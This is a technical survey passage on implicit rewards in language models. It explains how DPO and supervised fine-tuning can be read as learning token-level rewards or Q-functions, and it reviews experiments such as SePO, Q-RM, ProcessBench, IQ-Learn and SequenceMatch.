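Any policy is optimal for some reward, so computing a reward from a model doesn't show that the reward is useful. Preference labels supply the missing information about which responses people want. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) stores that information in the model's probabilities, and since 2024 researchers have used DPO-trained models to score individual tokens. These scores are somewhat informative, but they located errors poorly in tests in 2025 and 2026.

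### Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective

Solving the RLHF optimum for the reward gave $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that nobody can compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pointed out that comparisons make this term irrelevant. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

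$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is then the implicit reward, and the DPO loss is the usual reward-model loss applied to it:

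$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Writing rewards this way loses no generality, because subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward produces a reward of this form and leaves every comparison between responses to the same prompt unchanged.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 when it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

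### Every language model is a Q-function for some reward

This derivation treats a response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it for the token-level process. With a KL penalty, the soft Q-function includes a term for the reference model:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Since $\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$, the token's reward is

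$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

In the sum over a whole response, all the values cancel except the one at the prompt, which cancels between the two responses in a pair. The result is the DPO loss again, with each log-ratio written as a sum over tokens. Training on comparisons of complete responses therefore also fits a token-level reward.

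The paper proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this process. Any Q-function yields a reward through the inverse soft Bellman operator, and two different rewards can't have the same Q-function. At the last place in the responses where the rewards differ, the future values are equal because everything afterward is identical, so the Q-values must differ. The argument works without a discount factor because a text never returns to an earlier state.

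The paper concludes from this that every language model, whether a good assistant or a network with random weights, is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. To avoid the arbitrary constant in each state's logits, Rafailov and colleagues score tokens with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which depends only on probabilities. By the equation above, this score equals the token's reward plus the resulting change in soft value. It is an advantage, which measures how much the token improves the response's prospects.

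Unlike the underlying token reward, this advantage does not change under potential-based shaping. Comparisons covering every possible response would determine it completely. They would fix the responses' scores up to a constant per prompt, which is enough to determine the optimal policy and therefore the probability of each token. But a real dataset often compares just two responses to a prompt, and many different token scores fit that comparison equally well.

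### What one label changes

DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the implicit reward of every token is initially zero. Any later change in that reward comes from the labels and from how the network generalises them.

Suppose a user asks a toy model for the capital of Australia, and the model has three possible responses. Take $\beta = 1$ and let training adjust each response's logit separately. One copy trains on the demonstration "Canberra" until that response has a probability of 60%. Another trains on a label marking "Canberra" as preferred to "Sydney", until the implicit reward for "Canberra" is one point higher than for "Sydney".

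| Response | Reference probability | After demonstration | Log-ratio | After label | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 40% | 60% | 0.41 | 57.8% | 0.37 |
| "Sydney" | 30% | 20% | −0.41 | 15.9% | −0.63 |
| "It's Canberra" | 30% | 20% | −0.41 | 26.3% | −0.13 |

The SFT loss contains only the probability of the demonstrated answer. The other two responses become less likely because probabilities must sum to one, and the wrong answer, "Sydney", falls exactly as far as the correct rephrasing, "It's Canberra". The preference label specifically lowers the probability of "Sydney", while "It's Canberra" falls slightly, only through rescaling. Hundreds of demonstrations for the same prompt could also show that "Sydney" is worse, since experts would rarely write it, but SFT datasets usually have only one or a few responses per prompt.

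A single label fixes the direction of the gap but not its size. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the one-point gap in the example depends on when training stops. If many annotators judged the pair and 73% chose "Canberra", the loss would be lowest at a gap of one point. The label also doesn't establish whether "It's Canberra" is better than "Sydney". "It's Canberra" ends up higher in the table because it was not in the pair.

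The level of an implicit reward also needs careful interpretation. Rafailov and colleagues show that its average over the reference model's responses equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell during training, while the gap between them grew. A preferred response can therefore have a negative implicit reward, and training can shift probability from it to text that appears in none of the preference pairs.

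### The first evidence: altered summaries and beam search

To test credit assignment, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary so that it described a $250,000 offer for a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors, although the training labels covered only complete summaries. Two further examples, with a wrong injury and a wrong camera, gave similar results. The researchers reported no error rate for these few examples and called for larger tests.

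Their second experiment was about search. If a model is the optimal policy for its implicit reward, the most probable continuation is also the one with the best reward and future value, including the KL penalty. Beam search approximates the search for this continuation by keeping several partial responses, or beams, at each step. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-preferred ones. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation.

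GPT-J-6B trained with PPO also improved with two beams and got worse with more. This fits the theory, which applies to any policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, however it was trained. But the result is weak evidence that DPO had learned accurate values for individual tokens, since more probable text can be better for other reasons.

### Training on the tokens that matter

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SePO, a method that uses the token scores to choose which tokens in a dataset to train on. SePO first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO. The oracle scores every token in the dataset, and SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. It then trains a larger model on only those tokens.

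The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat won 15.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, after training with SePO, compared with 13.5% after DPO and 12.0% before either. Part of the gain may come from SePO's loss, which averages over tokens and has no reference model. SimPO, which shares those two features but trains on every token, reached 14.7%.

Varying the oracle gives better evidence that the scores matter. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of instruction following, a policy with 6.9 billion parameters had a win rate 9.15 points higher when the oracle had 1.4 billion parameters than when it had 70 million. When the oracle had been trained on less than 40% of the data, a small LLaMA model ended up worse than before training. If the tokens were chosen at random, the results would not depend on the oracle in this way. The method was less successful in mathematics and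 coding, where it had the best score in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained log-ratio rewards on automatic right-or-wrong labels for final answers and used them to score partial solutions. They proved that, for any policy and reference model,

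$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{\le t}\right].$$

This holds because the exponential on the right is the probability ratio for the whole response. The factor for the remaining tokens averages to one over the reference model's continuations, which leaves the ratio for the tokens so far.

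A partial solution's score is thus an average of the scores of its possible endings, weighted towards the good ones. Suppose the reference model's completions of a partial solution score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The ordinary average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 at $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments. With a small $\beta$, a mistake that the reference model sometimes recovers from may hardly lower the score. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the ordinary average and the best ending's score may be more accurate, because the average underestimates a step when the sampling model is weak and the best ending's score overestimates it.

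In the test, three language models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and the reward model chose one solution per problem. The DPO version averaged 50.4% accuracy, against 47.8% for the paper's own implementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many completions from it. A version that used only right-or-wrong labels instead of pairs reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd required about 39 times as much computation. Further training on step labels brought no improvement, though those labels were noisy.

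The generators' first attempts were right 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing solutions by the plain log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no reward training, raised this to 45.8%, a gain more than half as large as the best trained version's. Meta had already put the Llama model through preference training, so the score still depended in part on human comparisons.

Training Llama as a reward model with DPO cut its accuracy at solving the problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. In theory, a model is the optimal policy for the reward it encodes, so a good reward model should also solve problems well. But the labels constrain only the difference in reward between sampled solutions, and training may have moved probability to text that no label covered.

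### A separate Q-function

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* that the same model should not both generate text and score it, because a confident model can give high probability to a wrong answer. In one example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO gave high scores to line breaks but missed important numbers such as "$7". *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also illustrates DPO's imprecise assignment of credit to tokens.

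The alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), is a separate network whose logits score tokens but do not generate text. Its loss compares the average token logit in the preferred response with the average in the rejected one. The link to Q-values is approximate because it assumes an almost deterministic optimal policy and replaces an offset that varies between pairs with a constant.

Chen and colleagues trained reward models of the same size on the same pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used each to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH set, under PPO and under REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model's average accuracy was 45.3%.

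| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| Implicit process reward | 47.0% | 46.7% |
| DPO log-ratio | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Q-RM | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Q-RM clearly performed best here, and on GSM8K it needed about a twelfth of the training samples to match the accuracy reached with one score per response. The two log-ratio rewards helped slightly under PPO but did worse than a single score under REINFORCE, so finer-grained credit is not always better. Q-RM's advantage was less consistent in open-ended conversation, where another token-level reward beat it under PPO. Q-RM also ranked complete solutions less accurately than the single-score model, although it trained a better policy.

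### Has token-level credit held up?

The most direct test is ProcessBench, which measures how well a reward model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports 43.2 for an implicit process reward model with 8 billion parameters and 44.9 for the paper's own method, which trains a reward model to predict the final score at every token. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3, but it was also nine times as large.

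Nikulkov also trained reward models of several sizes on general preference data. The implicit reward of a 0.6-billion-parameter model picked the better response 73.6% of the time from only the first half of each response, while an ordinary reward model did no better than chance, so DPO does extract information about partial responses. But the implicit reward's accuracy rose to only 78.3% at 32 billion parameters, compared with 88.9% for Nikulkov's method. On complete responses, the 32-billion-parameter implicit reward was right 82.6% of the time and the ordinary reward model 93.5%.

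Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, attribute the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the sum of the token scores, and many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit the labels, but users then read the scores individually. They keep the log-ratio but change the loss so that the score after every token has to predict whether the solution will be correct. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised the ProcessBench score to 39.1, from 27.8 for DPO and 25.4 for the earlier implicit method. The new version used the same kind of outcome labels, so much of the weakness came from how researchers had trained the ratio.

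Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) offer a more favourable explanation in *Se-DPO*. They found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change considerably during DPO training, and they suggest that the noise others had seen belongs to its early stages. As evidence, they show that the ranking of tokens approaches the ranking at the final checkpoint, but any training run that converges would show the same pattern, whether or not the final ranking is right. Their method updates each token's weight during training. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

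*TLRS-DPO* (2026) builds on the log-ratio to estimate which tokens are risky to train on. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, instead use the gradients of an ordinary reward model to estimate how much each token affects the score. Their method beat GRPO, a common algorithm that gives every token in a response the same credit, in all four settings they tried.

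The other option is to collect finer labels. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 score each sentence on five qualities, but this improved on DPO by only about one point on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error. Detailed labels appear to matter more for finding mistakes in reasoning. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the strongest model in its ProcessBench comparison was again one trained on many step labels.

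## Does fine-tuning on demonstrations already learn a reward?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses no preference labels. Two papers in 2025 proved that the SFT loss is the IQ-Learn objective without its regulariser, so anyone with an SFT model can compute a token-level reward from it. But the proof does not show that this reward is reliable. SFT fits only the policy and does not favour any of the many rewards that could produce it, and a theorem meant to show that these rewards are reliable needs conditions that SFT does not meet. In practice, keeping the regulariser mostly affects how varied the model's text is and how well the recovered rewards track standard quality scores.

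### From IQ-Learn to the SFT loss

Li and colleagues set out the proof in *Beyond Imitation*. With a temperature of 1, no discounting and no regulariser, IQ-Learn maximises

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[V(s_1)\big].$$

The sum is the total recovered reward of a demonstration, and the last term is the most that any policy could earn from the same reward. Each token's reward can also be written as $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, and the intermediate values cancel when these rewards are added up. The total for one demonstration is therefore $\log \pi(y \mid x) + V(s_1)$. The demonstrations start from the same prompts $x$ that appear in the last term of $J$, so subtracting that term removes $V(s_1)$ as well:

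$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the quantity that SFT maximises.

*Beyond Imitation* states the result for undiscounted text, but the cancellation also works with a discount factor if each step's term is multiplied by that step's discount. This gives a weighted likelihood in which token $t$ counts $\gamma^{t-1}$ times as much as the first. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 100th token has a weight of 0.37 and the 500th less than 0.01, which is a poor way to learn long answers. Cundy and Ermon had already derived this weighted likelihood in *SequenceMatch* (2023), as a limiting case of their version of IQ-Learn for text. Garg and colleagues came close in 2021 with an objective for learning from a fixed dataset that was a log-likelihood plus a squared penalty. Dropping the penalty leaves SFT.

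*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) appeared a few months before *Beyond Imitation* and contains a matching proposition. Its starting objective subtracts the current state's value from each Q-value, rather than the next state's value. Each term is then already a log-probability, and the proof takes one line: the logits of a model trained to predict the next token maximise the likelihood, so they also solve this inverse problem. The proposition covers pretraining as well as SFT, and in pretraining the demonstrators are the people who wrote the web pages and books. The paper notes that, under this account, responses that are common in the training data receive a higher reward.

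### What SFT leaves undetermined

The equivalence doesn't determine a unique reward. In the earlier two-token example, adding 3 to both logits after a first A changed the token rewards but not the total reward for any response or the value at the root. $J$ is therefore the same for both sets of rewards, so SFT does not favor either. *Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges that the expert's true reward cannot be recovered.

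The size of the reward differences is also uncertain. Most SFT datasets have a single response per prompt. A flexible enough network can keep pushing the probability of that response toward 1, and the recovered reward of every alternative then falls without limit relative to it. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data, so the size of the differences depends partly on when they stop.

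Whether SFT "learns a reward" depends partly on what the phrase means. SFT learns log-probabilities, which determine how the recovered reward ranks complete responses to a prompt. The proof also lets us interpret SFT as maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrators' policy if they chose tokens as entropy-regularised optimal agents, but it provides no evidence that they did.

### The link between SFT and DPO

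Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, connect SFT to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They replace the entropy bonus in the inverse problem with a KL penalty towards the base model, so that the recovered reward has the same form as DPO's: a log-ratio between the policy and a reference model, plus a difference of values. Training on demonstrations then maximises

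$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

up to constants. The second term does not depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero and the loss is again that of SFT.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* presents this as the case where total variation distance measures the gap between policy and demonstrators. That label seems wrong, because in the original IQ-Learn analysis total variation arises only if rewards must stay within a fixed range, and the paper imposes no such range. Its derivation effectively uses no regulariser, as in the other two papers.

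Wang and colleagues also point out that, because the reference term has no gradient, nothing in the SFT loss keeps the model near its starting point. They suggest a lower learning rate as a substitute. With Mistral 7B, cutting the SFT learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. With Llama-3 8B and a smaller cut, the win rate rose from 17.3% to 19.4%. The advice looks useful, but these gains are weak evidence for the theory, since a lower learning rate could help for many reasons. It also didn't help in every case. When SimPO, a variant of DPO, was used instead of DPO, lowering the SFT learning rate reduced Mistral's score on Arena-Hard from 22.6% to 14.9%.

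SFT and DPO share a formula but do not necessarily learn the same reward. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues alternated four rounds of SFT with four rounds of DPO. The second DPO round brought the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 11.3%, and the SFT round after it lowered the rate to 8.9%. The third DPO round raised it to 12.9%, and the next SFT round lowered it to 8.4%. Demonstrations and comparisons evidently pushed the model towards different behaviour.

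They also tested whether an SFT model's logits behave like values. They split a dataset of conversations into four parts, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on each, and computed the log-sum-exp of the logits after every step of solutions to mathematics problems. The four copies ranked the steps in nearly the same order, and their rankings also correlated positively with those of Zephyr, which has a different base model. This agreement shows that the log-sum-exp is not random, but the SFT loss does not determine it, and the four copies inherited most of it from the same pretrained network. They also did not check whether highly ranked steps led to correct answers.

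### Is the recovered reward as reliable as the policy?

*Beyond Imitation* offers a theorem to support the use of SFT rewards. It concerns the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected number of times that a policy reaches state $s$ and chooses $a$ there. Write $\rho_E$ for the demonstrators' occupancy. In the game between a reward and a policy, let $\hat r(\pi)$ be the best reply to a given policy, meaning the reward that best separates the demonstrators from it after subtracting the penalty $\psi$. Let $r^*$ be the reward at the game's solution. According to Li and colleagues,

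$$\|\hat r(\pi) - r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu}\,\|\rho_\pi - \rho_E\|_*,$$

where the two norms are a matching pair and $\mu$ measures how strongly $\psi$ curves. If the policy is close to the demonstrators, the reward should be close to the right one.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best reply, the slope of the penalty equals the gap in occupancy, so $\nabla\psi(\hat r(\pi)) = \rho_E - \rho_\pi$. The same condition at the solution gives $\nabla\psi(r^*) = \rho_E - \rho_{\pi^*}$, which the paper sets to zero on the grounds that the solution's policy $\pi^*$ matches the demonstrators exactly. If the penalty has curvature $\mu$, its slopes at any two rewards differ by at least $\mu$ times the distance between them. Applying this to $\hat r(\pi)$ and $r^*$ gives the bound.

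The theorem therefore requires a curved penalty, but SFT and IQ-Learn are equivalent only when there is no penalty. Without a penalty, $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The reward player also has no best reply unless the policy already matches the demonstrators, because it can otherwise increase its gains without limit.

Exact matching causes a separate problem. If the slope of $\psi$ is zero at $r^*$, then $r^*$ is the reward that minimises the penalty, which for a squared penalty is zero for every token. An agent with an entropy bonus and no reward would spread its probability evenly over all possible responses, so it would match the demonstrators only if they wrote at random. In general, a penalised game produces a policy somewhat more random than the demonstrators.

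A question with two possible answers shows how this works. Suppose demonstrators give the right answer 80% of the time, and the penalty is $\mu/2$ times the sum of the two squared rewards. Solving the game for several values of $\mu$ gives:

| $\mu$ | Policy's probability of the right answer | Reward gap between the answers | Factor $1/\mu$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 0.40 | 1 |
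| 0.1 | 74.6% | 1.08 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 79.3% | 1.34 | 100 |
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | infinite |

The policy matches the demonstrators only in the last row, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Replacing $\rho_E$ in the bound with $\rho_{\pi^*}$, the occupancy at the game's actual solution, gives a corrected version that is easy to prove. But the table shows that the corrected guarantee is tight only when the penalty has shrunk the reward well below the gap that explains the demonstrators' behaviour.

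Even the corrected theorem concerns a different reward from the one people compute. If an SFT model gives the right answer 79% of the time and $\mu$ is 0.1, the best reply assigns 0.1 to the right answer and −0.1 to the wrong one, and both rewards go to zero as the model improves. The log-probabilities that people compute instead are −0.24 and −1.56. Dense-Path REINFORCE, the training method that *Beyond Imitation* builds on its theory, uses rewards based on log-probabilities, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments, not this theorem. The earlier warnings about near-ties and rare tokens still apply.

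### What changes when the regulariser stays

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the regulariser. Their loss is the SFT loss plus the squared penalty on recovered rewards described earlier, with a weight $\lambda$ in place of $c$, so setting $\lambda = 0$ reduces it to SFT. The values come from the model's own logits, so training needs no second network. Every term uses demonstrated text, so the model doesn't have to generate any. As explained earlier, any effect the penalty has on the policy must come from shared parameters or from prompts with several demonstrated responses.

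The first experiments used T5, a family of models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The researchers compared SFT, SFT with an added entropy bonus, IQ-Learn, and GAIL, the adversarial method whose reward comes from a classifier. IQ-Learn scored slightly higher than SFT on the tasks, most clearly in mathematics. It had a larger advantage in diversity, which they measured by how little a model's samples overlapped. An entropy bonus can also make samples more varied, but it lowered SFT's accuracy, and on XSUM a bonus of 0.1 ruined the larger SFT models.

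GAIL was hard to train because a language model can end its response at any point. If the classifier gives negative rewards, the model learns to stop immediately. If the rewards are positive, it tends to write up to the length limit. GAIL had to start from an SFT checkpoint and, for summaries, keep the SFT loss as well.

They also fine-tuned a small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on GSM8K, on summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and on WMT22, a set of 285 million English-German translation examples. IQ-Learn did better than SFT on all three when the sampling temperature was low, although SFT was as good or better over part of the range where accuracy was lower. The translation results are the most detailed. They use BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation:

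| $\lambda$ | BLEU on development set | BLEU on test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| 0.1 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

A penalty of almost any size, even a very light one, improved results by about two points. SFT was overfitting on this task, so the penalty may have helped mainly by preventing that.

Tests on smaller datasets support the same conclusion. SFT's scores rose and then fell as T5 trained on the smallest subsets of XSUM. IQ-Learn's scores did not fall, and adding an entropy bonus to SFT did not give it the same protection. IQ-Learn's advantage was larger for small datasets and for tasks with longer answers. The link to answer length fits the argument that imitation suffers from compounding errors, since early mistakes can cause more later ones in a longer answer, but longer answers also contain more tokens to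 overfit.

The extra computation was modest. The table gives the time per update in milliseconds, and its last column gives the time to sample a batch of text from the model.

| Model | SFT | IQ-Learn | GAIL | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 189 | 196 | 451 | 443 |
| T5-large | 422 | 606 | 1,064 | 1,345 |
| T5-XL | 1,031 | 1,355 | 1,410 | 1,823 |

IQ-Learn took 4% longer than SFT for the smallest model, but 44% and 31% longer for the other two. Larger batches may explain part of the difference. Sampling adds more time than this. An online version of IQ-Learn, which adds the model's own text to each batch, would take more than three times as long per step as SFT on T5-base. On GSM8K, the online version made T5-base's samples considerably more varied but its answers hardly more accurate.

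T5 and the small PaLM 2 are weak models by current standards. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* provides a later test of a related idea on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It adds a squared penalty on the recovered reward, measured relative to the base model, and then trains with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the penalised models were slightly worse than ordinary SFT models before DPO and slightly better after it:

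| Model | SFT | Penalised SFT | SFT, then DPO | Penalised SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6.3% | 5.1% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 21.5% | 23.1% |

On Arena-Hard, the penalty raised Llama's score after DPO from 21.1% to 24.7% but barely changed Mistral's. These small differences are at least consistent with what Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested but didn't test, that more varied models could be a better starting point for preference training.

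### Do the recovered rewards track quality?

Text has no true reward, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with standard task scores. They generated responses with PaLM 2 to every prompt in each validation set and added up the token rewards of each response. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between these totals and the task scores, which is 1 if both put the responses in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

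| Task | Score | SFT | IQ-Learn with online samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR summaries | ROUGE-1 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| TLDR summaries | ROUGE-2 | −0.04 | 0.41 |
| TLDR summaries | ROUGE-Lsum | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| WMT22 translation | BLEU | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| WMT22 translation | ChrF | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K mathematics | Accuracy with calculator | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K mathematics | Accuracy without calculator | 0.04 | 0.17 |

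The SFT column is evidence against using an SFT model's reward as it stands. Responses with higher totals did not score better on any of the three tasks, as they should have if likelihood measured quality. A response can be likely because it is short, bland or phrased in a common way. Filtering a large set of outputs by these totals would work about as well as choosing at random.

However, the comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage. A response's total reward is its log-probability plus the value at its prompt, and SFT leaves that value arbitrary, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Because the correlations cover responses to many different prompts, these arbitrary values could hide a relationship between likelihood and quality. IQ-Learn's squared penalty, in contrast, encourages consistent values across prompts. Ranking several responses to the same prompt would remove this problem. As discussed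 earlier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's plain log-probabilities helped to choose among solutions to the same mathematics problem, though that model had been through preference training. The near-zero correlations rule out SFT totals as a general quality score, but they leave open whether likelihood can help to rank answers to one question.

All the figures in the IQ-Learn column come from the online version, in which the model's own samples make up 10% of the mixture. The researchers found that these samples were important for consistent correlations across the tasks. Offline training applies the penalty only along demonstrated responses, so it does little to control the rewards of text the model itself writes, which is the text used in the test. Adding samples extends the penalty to such text. The samples need no labels, so the method still needs no preference data, but it loses the speed advantage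 of training on a fixed dataset. With samples held at 10%, a larger $\lambda$ gave higher correlations on translation.

ROUGE, BLEU and ChrF all measure overlap with a reference text, and the references resemble the demonstrations, so a reward that measured only similarity to the demonstrations could correlate well with these metrics. Accuracy on GSM8K is a more independent test, and its correlation with the reward was only 0.17. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the correlation is low because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward is a sum over every token before it. The same mismatch would arise in most uses where a long answer has to be correct.

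### Letting the model delete its mistakes

In many control problems, online training is valuable because it teaches an agent to recover from mistakes. A robot that drifts off a path can steer back to it. A language model only appends tokens, so it can't return to the state it was in before a wrong token. It can write a correction, but the wrong token stays in the context, and the demonstrations may contain no examples of continuing from a similar context.

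Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulated task in which an agent crosses a row of states and slips 10% of the time. When the agent could return after a slip, online training raised its success rate by more than 11% compared with offline training. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error. This would explain why online training added so little accuracy on GSM8K.

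Cundy and Ermon added a backspace action, which deletes the last token, so that the model can undo mistakes. They argue that the likelihood loss doesn't show how quickly errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of leaving the range of the training data at each token has a 37% chance of staying within that range for 100 tokens and less than a 1% chance for 500. The likelihood loss grows only in proportion to length, and it doesn't measure what the model does after a mistake.

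SequenceMatch is a version of IQ-Learn with two changes. First, its loss compares the demonstrations with an equal mixture of demonstrations and the model's own text, using a chi-squared divergence, which penalises text unlike the data more heavily than a likelihood loss does. Second, because human text contains no backspaces, the researchers created examples of their use by occasionally inserting a random token followed by a backspace into a demonstration. To save time, they stored the model's samples and reused them over several updates.

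The researchers tested SequenceMatch on Llama 2 7B, training only a small set of added parameters and the output layer. One task was addition and subtraction in different number bases, such as subtracting one base-7 number from another, with 5,000 training questions. SequenceMatch was more accurate than SFT, but only slightly when the training data contained no inserted errors. Inserting random digits, which look like real arithmetic mistakes, also helped SFT. Inserting tokens from the whole vocabulary helped only SequenceMatch, probably by teaching the model how backspace works. When the researchers started four answers with wrong digits, the SequenceMatch model deleted those digits every time and then gave a correct or nearly correct answer.

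On general web text, they used MAUVE, a measure of how closely a model's text resembles human text overall, on a scale up to 1:

| Training | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| SFT with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| SFT with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

Adding backspace to SFT made no difference, so the new loss matters. The comparison does not include the new loss without backspace, so it is unclear how much backspace contributes. SequenceMatch's lead over the simple repetition penalty is within the margin of error. SequenceMatch was also slightly worse than SFT at predicting held-out text, as expected, because it no longer optimises prediction alone.

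The demonstrators never pressed backspace in the training data. The researchers decided how often errors appeared and had each one deleted immediately, so the recovered reward for deleting a token reflects their choices, while the rewards for writing a token still come from the demonstrators.

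## How does Inverse-Q* train a model without preference labels?

Inverse-Q* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains a model using the differences between the token probabilities of two language models, or of one model under two different prompts. It needs no demonstrations or comparisons, but it assumes that one of the two gives better answers. The method is almost the same as on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model's probabilities guide every token. Human judgement enters through the choice of teacher. Despite its name, Inverse-Q* is not a version of IQ-Learn.

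### Estimating a better policy

Let $\pi_w$ be the stronger model and $\pi_l$ the weaker one. Inverse-Q* estimates a policy better than either by exaggerating the difference between them:

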